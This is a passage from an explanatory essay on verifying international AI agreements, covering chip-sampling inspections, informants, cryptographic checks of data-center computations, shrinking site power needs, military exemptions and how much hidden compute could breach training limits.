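Inspectors can detect missing chips without counting all of them. Suppose that a declared site should have 100,000 chips, but its owner has secretly moved 5,000 elsewhere. Each chip on the list then has a 95% chance of still being there. If inspectors choose 60 at random and ask to see them, the chance that at least one is missing is:

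1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95%

Chip inspections work only if the owner cannot pass off another chip as a missing one. Ordinary serial numbers are easy to fake, so inspectors would need more secure identification. They would also need cameras or frequent visits to stop the owner from returning missing chips just before an inspection.

Routine visits to declared sites don't uncover undeclared ones, so an agreement could allow challenge inspections, in which one country demands access to a place it finds suspicious. Satellite images or chip records could help the country decide where to look, even when they prove nothing on their own.

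Informants might provide the most direct evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, notes that data centers depend on researchers, equipment sellers and cooling technicians, any of whom could talk to an investigator. It also suggests sting operations in which agents pose as sellers of unregistered chips.

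It is hard to predict whether insiders or spies would expose a hidden program. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three largely separate layers of verification that states could set up with relatively little preparation. But in its assessment, the success of whistleblowing depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. During the Second World War, the attack on Enigma stayed secret, but Soviet spies got into the atomic bomb project.

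### Checking known computers

None of these searches would reveal a forbidden training run in a classified cloud region or a data center under government orders. Inspectors would have to find out what the computers were doing, preferably without seeing the government's data. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a method:

1. Devices in the data center's network record a short code for each piece of data that passes through. The code does not reveal the data, but anyone who later receives the data can check that it matches.
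2. The country sends the actual data and programs, in encrypted form, to a neutral data center that both sides have built and guard together.
3. Computers there check the data against the codes, so the country cannot substitute a harmless program for the one it really ran.
4. They test whether the work followed the rules and release only the result.

The devices would have to record all the traffic, and inspectors would have to make sure that the site had no hidden connections.

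Harack and colleagues do not think countries could verify compliance with rules about data center computations today, but they expect this to become possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Their forecast seems fairly robust to technical surprises, because they assumed that algorithms would improve quickly and that developers could spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency. It is less certain that governments would pay for the system or accept it. Many questions about the cost and difficulty of the network devices also remain unanswered.

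*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is similarly cautious, concluding that states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues also see a role for spies and satellites, because a country could pass every test at its declared sites while running a forbidden job elsewhere.

### Smaller sites

The same work needs less electricity every year. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that chip performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI performance about threefold a year. Together they would reduce the power needed 4.8-fold a year. If both trends continued, a training run that needs a 130-megawatt site today would need much less later:

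| Years from now | Better chips only | Better chips and algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 MW | 130 MW |
| 1 | 81 MW | 27 MW |
| 2 | 51 MW | 6 MW |
| 3 | 32 MW | 1 MW |

Within two years, the site's power use could fall below 10 megawatts, the level at which Clymer's program stopped recognizing data centers. The decline may be slower, because a hidden project might not have access to the newest chips and an agreement restricting AI research could slow the improvement in algorithms. The figures in the table also apply only if the government wants to match today's models. A developer with more compute could use the same improvements to build a better model.

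A government could also divide the work among many sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would use about 6 megawatts, enough for 5,500 American homes. Google has already trained its Gemini models across several data centers, though it had very fast links between them. Training across 20 distant sites would probably be less efficient, but a state willing to break a treaty might accept a cost increase of, say, 30%.

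Having more sites also gives investigators more chances. If each of the 20 had only a 5% chance of discovery, independent of the others, the chance that investigators would find at least one would be:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If each of the 20 sites has a 1% chance of being found, the chance that at least one is found falls to 18%. The risks would not be fully independent, because one informant might know about all 20 sites, or one successful disguise might protect them all. Still, splitting a project into smaller parts helps hide it only if each part becomes much harder to find.

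### Military sites

Governments are unlikely to let foreign inspectors into buildings that handle military secrets. If an agreement exempted these buildings completely, a government could move its chips there. Such an exemption could be large. Amazon plans 1.3 gigawatts of capacity for its government regions, and even if a tenth of that were in classified regions, it would be enough for 100,000 H100s.

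A government could also hide AI computers more easily on a military base. Bases have guards, restricted airspace and sometimes their own power supply, and nobody expects the people who work there to discuss their jobs. Scher and Thiergart, and Harack and colleagues, therefore recommend that governments keep AI computers away from sensitive military sites. Inspectors could then examine the AI chips without learning about weapons or intelligence operations.

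That advice may already be too late for some work. Intelligence agencies want classified clouds mainly so they can run AI models close to their secret data. As a compromise, inspectors might be allowed to count the chips entering a site and monitor its total power use from outside. This would limit how much compute the military could hide, but inspectors still would not know what it was doing with its declared chips.

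### How much hidden compute would matter?

A secret stock of 100,000 H100s would be about 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count. A government would need over ten million chips to own more than everyone else combined, ten times the number that Koopmanschap and Barten think might be unaccounted for. No government could hide that many with the present supply.

Breaking an agreement would take far fewer. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty to 10²⁷ in two others. If an H100 averages 400 trillion operations a second during training, about 40% of its peak speed, hidden sites of different sizes would reach the limits in these times:

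| Limit on training | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

MIRI's draft would also require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s on their own would need almost five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations, but a government might connect many such groups. Each group would use only about 20 kilowatts, far too little to be noticeable from the air.

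An agreement limiting training would make a small hidden stock of chips more valuable by holding back everyone else. Without an agreement, a secret site with 10,000 H100s would be unimportant, because it would have less than 1% of the capacity of Colossus 2 and companies would be training much larger models in public. If every company were limited to 10²⁴ operations, the same site could perform about 60 times that many in six months.

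The government might still fail to get a better model. It would need skilled researchers, who could not publish or ask outsiders for help, and it would have to run experiments before the main training run. It might also be unable to use the finished model widely without revealing that it existed.

The secret would not have to last long, however. NSA needed Harvest to keep running for years, but a government would need a hidden AI site mainly until training ended. It could then copy the model to ordinary computers and scatter the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, which would stretch three months to 25 years. Otherwise, inspectors would have to find a site with 100,000 H100s within about ten months under the loosest of these limits and seven hours under the strictest.
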